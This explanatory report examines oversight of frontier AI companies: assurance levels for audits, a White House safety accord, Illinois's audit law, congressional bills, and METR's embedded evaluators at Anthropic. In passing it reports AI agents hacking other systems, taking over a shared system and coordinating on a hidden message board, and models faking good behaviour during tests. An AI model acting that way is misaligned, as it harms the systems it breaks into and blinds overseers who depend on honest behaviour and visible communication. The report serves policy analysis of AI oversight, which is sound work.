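An auditor's conclusion is more reliable if the auditor could look wherever a problem might be. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could catch a company trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could still miss |
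|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, the reasoning it writes out, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Undisclosed models, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews across the company | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and differences between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
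| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

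An AAL-1 auditor might examine a system for three weeks and report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The report could be accurate and still reveal little about the company's other models. For example, an audit of GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it would not have covered the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, or the weaker safeguards on Sol during OpenAI's tests.

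At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests, check that the model they examine is the one the company sells, and ask staff how decisions are really made. An auditor at this level inside OpenAI in early July 2026 would have had a good chance of hearing that agents had taken over a shared system, because the company had opened a security incident. The auditor could more easily have missed the late-May sighting of the agents' message board, since only an internal team is known to have seen it.

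The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, do not exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. AAL-4 draws on arms control and would suit an agreement between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

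METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its use of interviews and private documents resembles AAL-2, but METR did not test the unreleased models itself, which even an AAL-1 auditor would expect to do.

Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. But they are frank about how much a cheap audit would miss.

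### What six companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers today's AI, despite its name. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

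1. controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The first layer is broader than most of the disclosure laws because it covers models in training. Under it, companies are also asked to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. Several signatories' models had done so that year.

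The accord gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The companies must therefore hire auditors before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

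Auditors under the accord report to the company's board. Mascellino mentions no duty to inform the government or the public, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring a firm on December 31 to spend three weeks on one public model.

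### What governments can see

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

Yearly audits are infrequent for this industry. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview nineteen days after the company released Opus 4.6. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes a different schedule for each part of the company. A yearly audit would be enough only for slow-changing things like safety culture, which auditors would review once or twice a year. They would look at training runs and serious incidents as they happened, and use automatic monitoring for a model's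 everyday behaviour.

Governments also test models themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have examined some models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders with early access can find problems a company's own staff have missed.

The legal basis for such tests is weak. An executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 lets the US government vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary for developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this with a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The UK institute had no legal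 power to demand a model when the government set it up in 2023. The European Commission gained access to Mythos by agreement with Anthropic, two months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules for such models.

Three proposals in the US Congress would put government testing on a firmer footing. None of them is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what officials would see and when:

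| Proposal | Main provision on evaluation | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Anything that happens before it takes effect, since most of its measures would need 18 months to start |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models that a company uses but never releases |
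| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, in its revised form | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Models that look dangerous but break no agreed standard |

The events of 2026 support putting evaluators inside companies. A requirement for approval before release would not have covered OpenAI's research prototype, and it would have come too late to cover Anthropic's private use of Mythos Preview. An official stationed at OpenAI in May could at least have asked about the agents' message board, but only if they had heard of it, and many of OpenAI's own staff had not.

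### Is there anything to audit yet?

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in September 2026 that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Accountants can check a company's figures against settled rules, but there are no such rules for deciding whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The companies' claims about this are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove, and no company has published a set of safety claims that covers all the important questions.

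Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists. They would pick an important question, such as whether a company's monitoring catches misbehaving models, look for new evidence about it, and publish as much of that evidence as they could. Readers would have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods. They now learn about these mainly from public papers and system cards, because legal and social obstacles make private sharing between rivals very difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is hard if both publish only a verdict.

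*Frontier AI Auditing* partly agrees, acknowledging that no accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. METR has also been cautious about the word "audit". In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or was providing meaningful oversight.

Three weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic made the case for confidentiality in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see this material and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

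The two positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic wants evaluators to publish some evidence and Cotra accepts some redactions. METR did not publish the prompts or code for its own report on the Hugging Face attack. Some secrecy also improves evaluations. If a developer can see the exact questions in a safety test, it can train a model to pass it, so *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should keep their tests secret from the companies.

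The conflict is over evidence that would help rivals train more capable models. Anthropic's concern is therefore most reasonable for a study of how fast its research is going, which is where it redacted the most.

But confidential review works less well for AI than for financial accounts. Two accountants who examine the same invoices should reach nearly the same total. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. A verdict without the evidence is much less useful when experts could reasonably disagree.

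### Working inside the company

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on October 14, 2026. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools.

An outsider who works alongside the staff doesn't have to know in advance which document to request. Somebody may mention a strange result over lunch, and the evaluator can ask to see it. This is useful because people who notice a warning sign often don't recognise it as one, as OpenAI's staff showed in May and June. But evaluators may come to like the people they are supposed to check, or to share their assumptions.

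The new terms also strengthen METR's right to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, whereas it could have vetoed the review that Jurkovic and colleagues wrote under older terms. EconoTimes emphasises that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore tell the public that it is worried, but it may not be able to explain why. In November, METR could at least tell readers that there was a gap and roughly how much it mattered.

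AI evaluators could also follow accountants in assuming the worst about whatever a client withholds without a good reason, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to justify dropping the planned check of how it splits its computing power, or accept an unfavourable finding.

### Independence, pay and people

Companies in other industries have often chosen and paid their own auditors, and this has repeatedly caused problems. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may suspect that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3 and above, and urges the industry to make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The accord's six companies are due to hire their auditors by the same date.

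METR took no fee from Anthropic in November, but it still can't do its work unless AI companies keep giving it access.

Auditors in other fields often try to keep any one client below 10 or 15 percent of their income. That would be hard in a field with so few clients. A firm that only audited the six accord companies, for equal fees, would get nearly 17 percent of its income from each. It could stay under the limit by taking other work, but that can also create conflicts of interest. Accenture, which Anthropic is also using as an evaluator, is a large consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a strict separation between auditing and consulting.

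Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. This considerably narrows the choice of evaluators, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and were paid partly in shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no stake in the company.

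The shortage of people is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion after its first weeks on the stock market. But METR's November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's full-time work and mainly addressed a single question at a single company. Placing six evaluators at each of the accord's six companies would require 36 people who understand, for instance, how a model might fake good behaviour during a test. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has an unusual interest in the subject because it was a victim of OpenAI's agents and is now in early talks to evaluate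 Anthropic.

Evaluators can also leak secrets, and one that works with several developers is an attractive target because it holds secrets from all of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. This risk should be lower when evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment, because the most sensitive files never have to leave the company.

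### Could officials act on what they learned?

An evaluator who finds a serious danger can warn the company and perhaps the public, but only a government can order the company to stop. The US government has forced models off the market once, in June 2026, when its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models made the company withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. The controls probably explain why Fable 5 was available so briefly after its release that month.

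Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, so they work poorly against a model that endangers people while it runs on its developer's own computers, as OpenAI's research prototype did in July. Officials would instead need the power to make a company pause training or internal use of such a model.

The public also knows little about how officials would make the decision. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order required, but declined to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the White House to release it, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules and that people in a democracy must be able to oversee their government. Officials may have good reason to hide the exact tests, since developers could train models to pass them, but that reason doesn't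 apply to which models the framework covers or what happens when one fails. Kokotajlo feared that the White House would know about a dangerous system while the public did not, and a secret framework makes that more likely.

The bills in Congress would let officials block dangerous models directly, but officials would still have to decide when to do so. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR could only estimate a wide range for the company's speed-up. A regulator with the same evidence would have to decide whether to stop a company worth about a trillion dollars, without an agreed standard for how fast is too fast.
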